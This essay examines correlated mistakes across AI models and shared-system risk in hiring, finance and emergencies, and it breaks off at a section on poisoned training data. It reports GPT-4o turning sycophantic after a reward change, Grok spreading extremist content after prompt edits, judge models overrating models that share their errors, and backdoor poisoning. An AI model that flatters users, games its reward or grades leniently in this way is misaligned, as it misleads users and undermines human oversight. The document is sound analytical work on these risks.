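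Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models guessing at random among them would pick the same one a third of the time. The models in the study did so 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

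On the Hugging Face data, the agreement rate was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and about 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture (the underlying network design). On Helm, a shared developer added only 2 points. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement rate was about 13 points higher, even after allowing for the developer. This is a problem for a company that wants variety, because it would naturally buy the two most accurate models it could find.

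Some of the agreement is hard to explain from public information. On about 22% of the Helm questions, a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs, and compared a sample of the ratings with ratings they made themselves. The models tended to depart from the human ratings in the same direction, so if one model underrates an applicant, others may well do the same. This is weaker evidence of shared error than the multiple-choice results, though, because people disagree about résumés and the models may have shared a different opinion rather than made the same mistake.

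A second opinion is less valuable when models agree on wrong answers. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they are independent, they agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on a wrong one about 1.3% of the time, so an answer they share is wrong about 2% of the time. Now suppose both are wrong on 12% of the questions (an invented figure) and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, as on Helm. They then agree on the right answer 72% of the time and on a wrong one 7.2% of the time, so an answer they share is wrong about 9% of the time, although each model is still 80% accurate.

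Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, put this kind of agreement on a single scale. Their measure, κ_p, compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

κ_p = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, uses the probability that each model gives to each option. For every question, you multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products, and then you take the average over all the questions. The result is the chance that answers drawn from the two models would match. For questions with k options, the expected agreement is

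c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to land on the same wrong option.

In the example above, c_obs is 0.72 + 0.072 = 0.792 if the models are certain of their answers, and c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04/3 ≈ 0.653. So κ_p is 0.139/0.347, or about 0.4. κ_p is 0 when the models agree as often as independent models would, higher when their mistakes are more alike, and negative when they disagree more than expected by chance. An older measure, error consistency, was based only on whether each model was right or wrong, so it counted two different wrong answers as agreement.

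Goel and colleagues found that κ_p rises as models become more capable, which fits what Kim's group found about accuracy. A plausible reason is that better models no longer make the mistakes peculiar to each model, but still make the ones that are hard to avoid. But both groups studied models mostly from 2024 or earlier, and a newer result suggests the opposite.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest-style problems. The programs failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, especially on extreme inputs, such as the largest number a problem allows. But the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. For example, the overlap between GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash was about a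 third of that between two weak models.

These findings are compatible. Nogueira and colleagues recorded which tests a program failed, while the two earlier groups recorded which wrong option a model chose. The "strong" models in the coding study were also only the best of a group that included several small or old ones. It is therefore still unclear whether the newest models are growing more alike in their mistakes, and the evidence does not support treating the 2025 claim as a general rule about how models change as they improve.

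The coding study gives clearer evidence about copies of one model. Having five programs vote achieved 44% of the improvement in reliability that would have been possible if they had failed independently, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional solution made almost no difference to which tests the programs failed. If this holds outside coding, two businesses that use the same model can't count on their different instructions to prevent it from making the same mistakes for both.

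### AI systems that check one another

AI developers increasingly use one model to grade another's answers, because people can't read them all. A mistake that both models make is especially damaging here, since the grader will mark it as correct.

Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers to questions from a difficult test, without an answer key. One judge, a version of the Chinese model Qwen, marked a much smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and Meta's Llama 67%. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the small Qwen scored 41% and Llama 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, including models from other families, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

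Kim and colleagues found a related distortion in multiple-choice tests that used one model's answers as the key. Each judge model overrated weaker models, because it shared many of their mistakes, and underrated stronger ones, because it marked them wrong whenever they correctly answered a question it had got wrong. A company that uses one model to choose another may therefore pick the wrong one, and it can find out only by checking a sample against answers known to be right.

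The same problem arises when one AI agent writes code and another reviews it. Ghanem proposes a test for it. Suppose the writing agent puts a security flaw into 10% of its programs, and the reviewing agent misses 20% of flaws that somebody else planted. If the two agents' mistakes are independent, 2% of programs should get through with a flaw. If 5% actually do, the ratio of the actual rate to the expected rate is 2.5, so the reviewer misses the writer's flaws 2.5 times as often as the planted ones.

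Using a different company's model may not bring this ratio down to 1. Ghanem points out that developers train on much of the same public data, and sometimes build on the same base models and test against the same benchmarks. A conventional program that checks for memory errors works differently from a language model, so it can catch memory errors that both agents miss, but not other kinds of flaws. Ghanem hypothesizes that related models writing, defending and attacking the same software would all fail together, but no one has yet measured the ratio across such a pipeline as a whole.

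### How much agreement is too much?

All of these comparisons need a baseline for how often the systems would agree if they were independent. Jo, Garg and Raghavan argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) that the choice of baseline largely decides the result. Nikhil Garg also worked on the 2025 study with Kim, so this is partly a criticism of his own earlier method.

Suppose two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. From their accuracy alone, you would expect them to match (both right or both wrong) on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the questions. Now suppose 50 of the questions are easy and both models always get them right, while on the other 50 each model independently has a 40% chance of being right. They would match on all 50 easy questions and about 26 of the hard ones (0.4² + 0.6² = 52%), for a total of about 76. That is 18 more than accuracy alone predicts, but a baseline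 that also accounts for difficulty would predict about 76.

The models may not be independent, though. Usually the only evidence that the 50 questions are hard is that the models got them wrong. If they were all chemistry questions, and both models had learned their chemistry from the same poor website, the answers could look exactly as they would if the questions were hard. An analyst with only these two models would again attribute the matches to difficulty. If a third model, trained on better material, got nearly all the chemistry right, the questions would no longer look hard, and the analyst could see that the first two models share a weakness.

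Jo and colleagues found both effects in real data. They reanalyzed the Helm and Hugging Face answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so an unusually tempting wrong answer counted as a difficult item. In most cases the excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

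When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess agreement. It appeared only as they added models from other companies. A group of very similar models can hide its own similarity, because anything they all get wrong looks difficult. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which kinds of agreement count as innocent, and defend that choice.

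On the Hugging Face data, Jo and colleagues conclude that some real excess remains. The models fall into two clusters that reflect who made them and how, and differences between subjects such as maths and reading don't account for the split. On Helm, they can't tell whether the models are independent once difficulty is taken into account, or all so alike that the similarity doesn't show in the data.

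Comparisons between pairs are more reliable than the overall averages. Difficulty could make every pair of models agree too often, but it doesn't easily explain why programs from the same model fail together more than programs from different models on the same problems, or why those two models from Google and Writer agreed almost perfectly when most pairs didn't. The evidence that shared weights and shared origins produce shared mistakes is therefore fairly strong, and stronger than the evidence that the whole industry is converging.

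A shared mistake harms the bank's customers equally whatever its cause. Knight and Leveson said much the same about their programs, arguing that it matters to someone running the software that the versions fail together, but not why. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy. If some fraud is hard to spot, a second model of similar quality will miss it too, and the bank would do better to send doubtful payments to a specialist. If both models learned the same false rule, a model with a different training history could catch the error. To find out which it is, the bank would need to test both models, and preferably some unrelated ones, on old payments it already knows to be honest or fraudulent.

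## Whether varied systems are safer than one shared system

Farmers who plant a single variety of a crop can lose the whole harvest to one disease. By analogy, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones, and polyculture when they rely on different ones. Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, which is one reason to think polyculture is safer. But a firm that avoids the shared system may have to use a worse one, and researchers disagree about how much harm sharing does. Most of the debate so far has been about hiring.

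### Why firms share an algorithm that makes hiring worse

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) makes the best-known case against monoculture, and its argument doesn't depend on a disaster or a biased algorithm. In its model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with a vendor's algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. The recruiters make independent mistakes, but the vendor gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

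The numbers are easy to work out in the Mallows model, one of the standard models of ranking that Kleinberg and Raghavan use. Every pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed number, and a more accurate ranker has a higher number. Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm, and that the number is 2 for the recruiters and about 2.17 for the algorithm. A recruiter then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire depends on what both firms do:

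| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both firms adopt it, each gets 61.8, compared with 62.1 if both keep their recruiters. The loss occurs when a ranking wrongly puts the best candidate last. Two firms that share the algorithm both miss the best candidate 12.7% of the time. With separate recruiters, this happens 11.6% of the time, because the second recruiter may notice someone the first overlooked.

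Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that in the Mallows model, however good the recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm has this effect. They compare the effect to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

The loss in this example is less than half a percent, though, and the paradox arises only when the algorithm is slightly better than the recruiters. If the algorithm put the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time, the firms would do better by sharing it. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small. One is about 4%, and in another example, with three firms, the average value is .551 instead of .552. The loss can be much larger when a bad hire costs a firm more than the person produces. In another standard ranking model, called Plackett-Luce, sharing has no effect.

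*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a wider gap. In it, 1,000 job seekers, half of them highly productive, apply to two firms with 250 jobs each. Each firm's AI agent reads either CVs or reference letters and scores every applicant. The score is the applicant's true productivity (1 or 0) plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. CVs and letters are equally informative, but the noise in one is independent of the noise in the other.

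If both agents read CVs, they give identical scores, and the firms make offers to the same people. They fill their 500 jobs by setting the pass mark at 0.5, and a productive applicant gets a job with probability

P(1 + noise > 0.5) ≈ 0.69

If one agent reads CVs and the other reads letters, everyone has two chances to pass. Too many people would pass at 0.5, so the firms have to raise the mark to about 1.05. A productive applicant scores below that mark 52% of the time, and misses out only if both scores are too low:

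1 − 0.52² ≈ 0.73

Since half the applicants are productive and half of all applicants get jobs, these are also the shares of productive people among the hires. The firms hire about 364 productive workers instead of 346, although neither agent is more accurate than before.

The firms could in principle arrange to read different things, but Ballestero and colleagues also found that language models are worse than people at choosing different answers when rewarded for doing so. Firms that leave the choice to their agents may therefore not get much variety.

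### People whom every system rejects

A second objection is that a shared algorithm can shut the same person out of a whole field of work. Creel and Hellman argued this in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), and Bommasani, Creel and others raised the same concern that year. The critic Cathy O'Neil describes Kyle Behm, who was turned down for one job after another. He eventually learned that the firms were all using the same hiring test, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

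Different products can fail the same person too. In 2023 Toups and colleagues studied commercial AI services that classify text, images and speech, and found that every available service misclassified some of the same inputs. When one service improved, most of the benefit went to people its competitors already classified correctly.

The best evidence from hiring itself comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). It uses records from December 2018 to December 2022 from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. For each client, pymetrics trains a model on the game results of at least 50 people who already do the job and, for comparison, random profiles from its database.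 It then uses the model to decide which applicants to recommend. It did not recommend about 42% of applications, and employers are unlikely to consider those any further.

Only 42 of pymetrics's 555 models served more than one employer, but the company reused a person's game results for 330 days, so different models often scored the same results. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each application had independently had a 42% chance of failing, only about 3% would have got none. Of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, which is only about 21 people.

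These people may simply have been weak candidates, since someone who is bad at a kind of work might be rejected everywhere even if every employer judged independently. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of how good the applicants were. They compared their data with an earlier experiment, in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Those applicants were rejected everywhere they applied almost exactly as often as they would be if the companies judged independently. The contrast could reflect the shared vendor, but it could also arise because the economists had designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, which left the companies few weak candidates to agree about. The comparison therefore can't separate the vendor's effect from the quality of the applicants, which is the same problem as telling shared mistakes from hard questions.

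Bommasani and colleagues also scored 939 applicants with 495 of the company's models. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But an applicant would need to apply for 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models were independent.

The pymetrics models predate today's AI products, and a model that scores games may behave quite differently from one that reads CVs. In *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, Bommasani and colleagues note that vendors are now building hiring tools on language models and agents. No comparable records exist for these newer tools.

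### With a fixed number of jobs

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that most objections to monoculture fail. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper, so the debate is not between two entirely separate groups of researchers.

When the number of jobs is fixed, a person rejected by one firm can still be hired by another that uses the same algorithm. The first firm hires the person at the top of the list, the next firm hires the runner-up, and so on. With 100 people and 90 jobs, ten people go without work whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. In the example with CVs and letters, 500 people always go without work. Of those 500, 154 are productive if both firms read CVs, and 136 are if one firm reads CVs and the other reads letters.

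Each pymetrics model, by contrast, has a fixed pass mark and can turn down any number of people. Hedden and Raghavan reply that passing a first screen is worth little to someone who doesn't then get the job. An interview may give people practice or confidence, but if one more person gets a job, someone else must go without. On this view, the 4% figure describes who gets considered and doesn't show how many people are unemployed.

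A shared algorithm might still leave the same people out of work year after year, which would be worse than spreading unemployment around. Hedden and Raghavan point out that polyculture can do this too. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates in the order Ann, Bob, Cat, and the other ranks them Cat, Bob, Ann. Ann and Cat get the jobs. The next year both rankings reverse, and Ann and Cat get the jobs again. Bob, second on every list, is unemployed in both years. With a shared ranking, the reversal would have moved last year's bottom candidate to the top.

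The example shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often it does. Hedden and Raghavan also assume that a decent algorithm will respond when people gain experience or qualifications. The pymetrics system reused the same game results for most of a year, so a candidate who improved during that time would have had no way to show it.

Another claim is that a single algorithm is more likely to exclude a whole group, such as people of one race, because one algorithm is more likely to have a given bias than ninety are to share it. But under polyculture, a group can miss out without being at the bottom of any list, as Bob did. Which system is safer depends on how biased the algorithms are. If every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, polyculture is safer, because the algorithms may put different groups there. If none of them is that biased, a shared algorithm can't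 exclude a whole group in this way, but a mixture still might.

Hedden and Raghavan add that bias should be easier to find when there is only one algorithm to examine. The pymetrics study partly supports this. Overall, the company's models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, which passes the usual American test that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the most favoured group's. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, they found that Black applicants fell below four-fifths, by a statistically significant margin, in 10.6% of positions. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates. Researchers could hardly have found this if 1,746 recruiters had made the decisions privately. But an earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers had pooled all the applications and missed it. One set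 of records makes bias easier to find only if the vendor lets outsiders see it and somebody analyses it in the right way.

### What a shared system loses, and how much of it an ensemble recovers

Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture wastes information. If both firms read only CVs, neither uses the letters. They propose an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines several others. Suppose both firms in the hiring example used one system that averaged the CV and letter scores. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of about 0.71, and the pass mark returns to 0.5. A productive applicant then gets a job 76% of the time, compared with 73% when the firms read different things and 69% when both read only CVs. Sharing one system is now the best of the three options, because both firms use both sources for every applicant.

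In simulations with 1,000 candidates, Hedden and Raghavan got the same order: the ensemble came first, polyculture a close second, and the ordinary shared algorithm last. But they doubt that firms could always build such an ensemble. If one vendor gives a personality test and another reads candidates' social media, a combined system has to pay for both. Combining the judgments of every hiring manager would mean collecting them all, which is work firms bought the algorithm to avoid. Even if an ensemble makes better decisions than its parts, it is still a single system that could stop for everyone at once or pass on a bad update to everyone.

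A shared system can also get stuck on a mistake over time. If a new treatment fails its first few patients, the system may stop recommending it, and then no further evidence can correct the mistake. Separate systems may have different early results, and one may keep recommending the treatment long enough to show that it works. Hedden and Raghavan proved that if each system picks whichever of two options looks best so far, a group of separate systems is more likely than a shared one to identify the better option over a long enough period. They consider this perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture. A shared system can avoid the problem by trying uncertain options now and then, as Google and Netflix do, but a hospital has less freedom to experiment than a film website.

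Competition also limits the damage in hiring. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that when firms choose freely among sources of advice, the best possible total value of their hires is at most twice what they actually get. (This is Robert Kleinberg, and the 2021 paper is by Jon.)

The proof compares the hires firms make when each pursues its own interest with the best possible set of hires. If at least half the value of the best set is in people other firms have already hired, the actual total is at least half the best one, because those people are working somewhere. Otherwise, at least half the value is still available when each firm's turn comes, and a firm could get its share by switching its source of advice. Since the firms have not switched, they must already be doing at least that well.

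The result requires that each source be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Without that condition, the loss has no limit. A guarantee that society keeps at least half the possible value may be reassuring in economics, but it is too weak for safety systems such as fire alarms.

### Emergencies, where the number of losses isn't fixed

The exclusion argument fails in hiring because when one applicant is rejected, another gets the job. Hedden and Raghavan say that lending and college admissions are roughly similar, and leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. But in many emergencies nobody gains when a system makes a mistake. For example, failing to predict a flood in one town doesn't prevent a flood in another.

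Suppose 1,000 people have the early signs of a dangerous infection, and each visits two hospitals. Each hospital's AI system misses 10% of cases. If the two systems make independent mistakes, about ten people go undiagnosed at both hospitals. If both hospitals use the same model and it makes the same mistakes in both places, 100 do. That leaves 90 more people untreated, with no benefit to anyone else. The exclusion objection applies here as its supporters intended, because the second hospital catches none of the cases the first one missed.

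If each patient visits only one hospital, about 100 are missed whether or not the hospitals share a model. Sharing affects which patients are missed, and perhaps how many are missed on the same day, but not the average number. If a hospital has 50 beds for 60 patients who all need one, ten will go without however the software ranks them, so the argument about hiring applies again. An emergency can include both kinds of decision, since doctors may have to recognise a disease and then ration the beds.

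Using varied models can also be less safe than sharing one if each is much less accurate. If one model misses 10% of patients and two independent alternatives each miss 35%, about 12% of patients will be missed by both alternatives, which is worse than the 10% missed by using the good model twice. In this example, variety helps only if each alternative misses less than about 32%. In practice, the threshold would be lower because different models' mistakes usually overlap.

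### What a second supplier buys

A firm that depends on one supplier has a concentration risk, because the supplier might fail, raise its prices or withdraw the product. A firm has a correlation risk if its AI system reaches the same conclusions as everyone else's. Buying from a second supplier reduces concentration risk as long as the two don't share a data centre or some other dependency, but it reduces correlation risk only if the two models judge cases differently.

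*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a model to estimate how much a financial firm would need to set aside against an AI agent's rare, large losses. For one agent alone, the firm would need $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, it would need only $153 per agent, because losses from some agents tend to be offset by better results from others. If all 256 share a base model, it would need $782 per agent, which raises the total for the fleet from about $39,000 to about $200,000. These figures depend on how strong a link the paper assumes between the failures of agents that share a base model.

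Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, argue that diversifying across providers may achieve little. They gave seven language models from several companies the same 64 trading situations, and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value. What remained was similar across models, and more so for pairs of capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no statistically significant difference. They estimate that combining even an unlimited number of such traders would still leave about half the variance of a single one, because the shared part doesn't average out.

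This is weak evidence that it doesn't matter who made a model. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and no company made more than two of the models, so only about three pairs could have shared a maker. A comparison this small could easily miss an effect of ordinary size. Kim's group, with 349 models, found that models from the same developer agreed more often on wrong answers. The shared part of the trades also may not be a mistake, since good traders might all respond sensibly to the same price trend.

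Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in a single share over 100 rounds. The true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after another third. The market contained AI traders and "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. With ordinary news, prices were more accurate when there were more AI traders. At full participation, the gap between price and true value averaged about 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model.

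In a second version, every AI trader received eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When the value rose to 120 and the price was still near 100, a trader who believed the comments would think the share was overpriced and sell it. With only AI traders in the market, prices were five to seven times as far from the true value as with noise traders alone. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time.

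Part of this result follows from the design, because noise traders don't read the news and so false news can't affect them. A market of human investors might have believed the comments too. Ross and colleagues used only one model in each market, so they didn't test whether a mixture of models would have been less affected. The simulation still shows that agents which make a market more accurate on ordinary days can make it much less accurate when they all rely on the same false source.

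In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested a mixture of AI systems in a simulated freight market. Fifty AI agents chose among 20 haulage companies every day for 30 days. On the first day, agents running OpenAI's GPT sent between 34 and 38 of their 50 requests to the same company, and agents running Claude and Gemini also chose that company more often than any other. Dividing the agents among the three AI providers had no clearly detectable effect on how concentrated the market became.

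Telling the agents how much capacity each haulier had left worked much better. It reduced concentration by a third and doubled the customers' gains. Prices also helped, because the agents began to try cheaper newcomers as the popular company became more expensive. The agents stayed much alike, but they now had a reason to choose differently. Emergency planners might learn more from this than from a comparison of AI vendors. A navigation service that tracks which roads are filling up can send evacuees along different routes, even if every car uses the same model.

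Variety in training data may matter more than the number of models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies what happens when developers train several models on one dataset. Suppose a group makes up one person in 1,000, and the dataset contains 1,000 people chosen at random. The chance that the dataset includes nobody from the group is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. All the models may then fail that group, however many there are, because none was trained on an example from it. With 5,000 people, the chance falls to less than 1%. If a mistake instead comes from chance events during training, retraining on the same data with a different random start can help. A buyer who wants variety therefore needs to ask what data each supplier used to train its model, although suppliers seldom disclose this.

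### What regulators require

Financial rules deal mainly with concentration. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Before relying on a supplier for an important function, firms must consider how hard that supplier would be to replace, and they need a plan for leaving it. European supervisors can also designate a supplier as critical to the financial system and oversee it directly. Their first list, in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Britain has a similar regime for suppliers that the Treasury designates.

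These rules would help a bank survive the loss of a supplier, but they don't require it to find out how often its model makes the same mistakes as its competitors' models. Regulators have mostly issued warnings about shared mistakes. elmerdata's *Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in April 2025 that AI traders might take "increasingly correlated positions" because so many firms use a few vendors' models or the same data. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, said that supervisors needed a better view of such exposures.

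Hiring rules focus on discrimination. The EU's AI Act treats software that selects job applicants as high-risk by default. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, but the audit isn't designed to show how many employers use the same tool or whether they all reject the same people. The city's guidance also appears to allow a vendor to merge data from many employers, which could hide the kind of bias that Bommasani and colleagues found when they examined each position separately. They recommend that agencies monitor monoculture as a risk of its own. Creel and Hellman would consider going further and legally barring one company's algorithm from dominating a whole sector.

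No single bank or employer can measure correlation, because it depends on which systems the others have bought. Ross and colleagues propose that supervisors audit it across whole populations of models, much as they already watch for risks that many banks share. A supervisor would have to run different firms' systems on the same cases, and would need the power to make firms and their suppliers take part.

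## A single change or attack that reaches every copy

A shared mistake may be in a model from the start, but somebody can also introduce one later. When a provider alters what its copies run on, the bank's help desk and the chat app may both behave differently by the next morning. An outsider can have a similar effect by exploiting a weakness that every copy has. There are five main routes:

| Route | Who can make the change | How fast it spreads | What stops or reverses it |
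|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | The provider | Hours to days | Returning to the old version |
| Standing instructions | The provider, or the business that runs the deployment | Minutes to hours | Restoring the old text |
| Shared software component | Its maintainers, or a thief with their passwords | As fast as firms install it, often automatically | Removing the bad version and replacing any stolen keys |
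| Poisoned training data | Anyone whose text a developer collects | Months, until the next model comes out | Filtering the data, or retraining |
| Hostile text | Anyone who can put text where agents will read it | As fast as agents read it | Filters, tighter permissions, retraining |

### New weights: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and revised it several times under the same name. A revision in April 2025 caused the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please users "sycophancy".

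OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline of the episode, which lasted about five days. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched the early signs for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night engineers changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday they began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems.

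ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces. The update could have reached at most that many people.

The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a reward signal rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

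OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of real users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results.

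The A/B test was probably misleading, because it measured approval and flattery wins approval. A larger test would have made the same wrong result look more certain. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good. It also promised to announce subtle updates. It hadn't announced this one, so users had no particular reason to look for a change.

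### Changed instructions: Grok in May and July 2025

A provider can also change a model's behaviour by editing its standing instructions, known as the system prompt. xAI did this at least twice in 2025, whether by accident or through misconduct, to the version of Grok that answers posts on the social network X.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about other subjects. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked about a player's statistics and got a reply about "white genocide". The episode lasted a few hours. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

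Testing missed the fault because the change bypassed the usual checks. xAI said someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), and promised further checks on what employees could alter. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. After the May incident, xAI published Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where outsiders could at least see the official instructions.

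The July case began with an authorised change. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated code that fed into the bot on X, and the update brought back old instructions that the company had stopped using. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. Over the next day Grok praised Hitler and echoed extremist posts. Staff noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and ran experiments to find which lines were responsible. xAI disabled the bot after the code had been live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account at length.

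xAI's explanation concerned the instructions and not its testing, so the reason nobody caught the fault beforehand is a matter of guesswork. The instructions did the most harm when Grok was replying to people who were already posting hateful things. A tester who asked it ordinary questions one at a time might have seen nothing wrong.

Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that the freeze applied to Grok's account on X and that people could still talk to the chatbot privately. A bad instruction affects only the deployments that receive it, in this case one very public bot, while new weights affect every deployment that uses the updated version.

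The old instructions may not have been the whole cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out that xAI had edited Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". According to Maginative, Elon Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through the prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". If he was right, deleting the instructions removed the trigger but left the underlying tendency in the weights.

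### A shared component: LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source component that lets a program send requests to many companies' models in one standard way. A bank that keeps a second AI provider in reserve might well reach both providers through LiteLLM, and its access to both would then depend on the same component. Some firms have LiteLLM without choosing it, because other AI tools include it.

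On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which programmers download Python components. The altered versions stole passwords and access keys from the machines that installed them. LiteLLM's developers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner they used to check their own code (*Security Update*, 2026). According to Datadog Security Labs, the attack was part of a campaign that had already compromised several other programming tools and that reached telnyx, a component for telephone services, three days later. Keys stolen from one project's developers can let the attackers into the next project.

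According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first warning came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked the altered versions a little over an hour later. Programs had downloaded them more than 119,000 times by then. But LiteLLM put the exposure at about 40 minutes in its statement, while also warning anyone who installed the component during a period of more than five hours.

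The number of victims must be lower than the number of downloads. Many computers automatically copy the whole index, and each copy counts as a download, as a contributor to the Python forum thread *liteLLM compromised?* points out. The download count still shows how quickly a change can spread when firms install the newest version automatically. Programs normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 260,000 times in two and a half hours, so nearly half of the installations took the newest version.

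Trend Micro (2026) says that the attack was discovered because a bug in the malicious code crashed people's machines. Better-written code could have kept stealing keys for much longer. Blocking the download did not help firms whose keys had already been stolen, and each of them had to replace its own keys.

The attack didn't alter any model's answers. But a component like this can carry every request a business sends and every answer it gets back, so a different attack on it could presumably have changed both.

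### Poisoned training data

An attacker can try to poison a model by planting text on the public web in the hope that a developer will train on it. If this works, the model learns a hidden behaviour, known as a backdoor, that appears only when its input contains a particular trigger.

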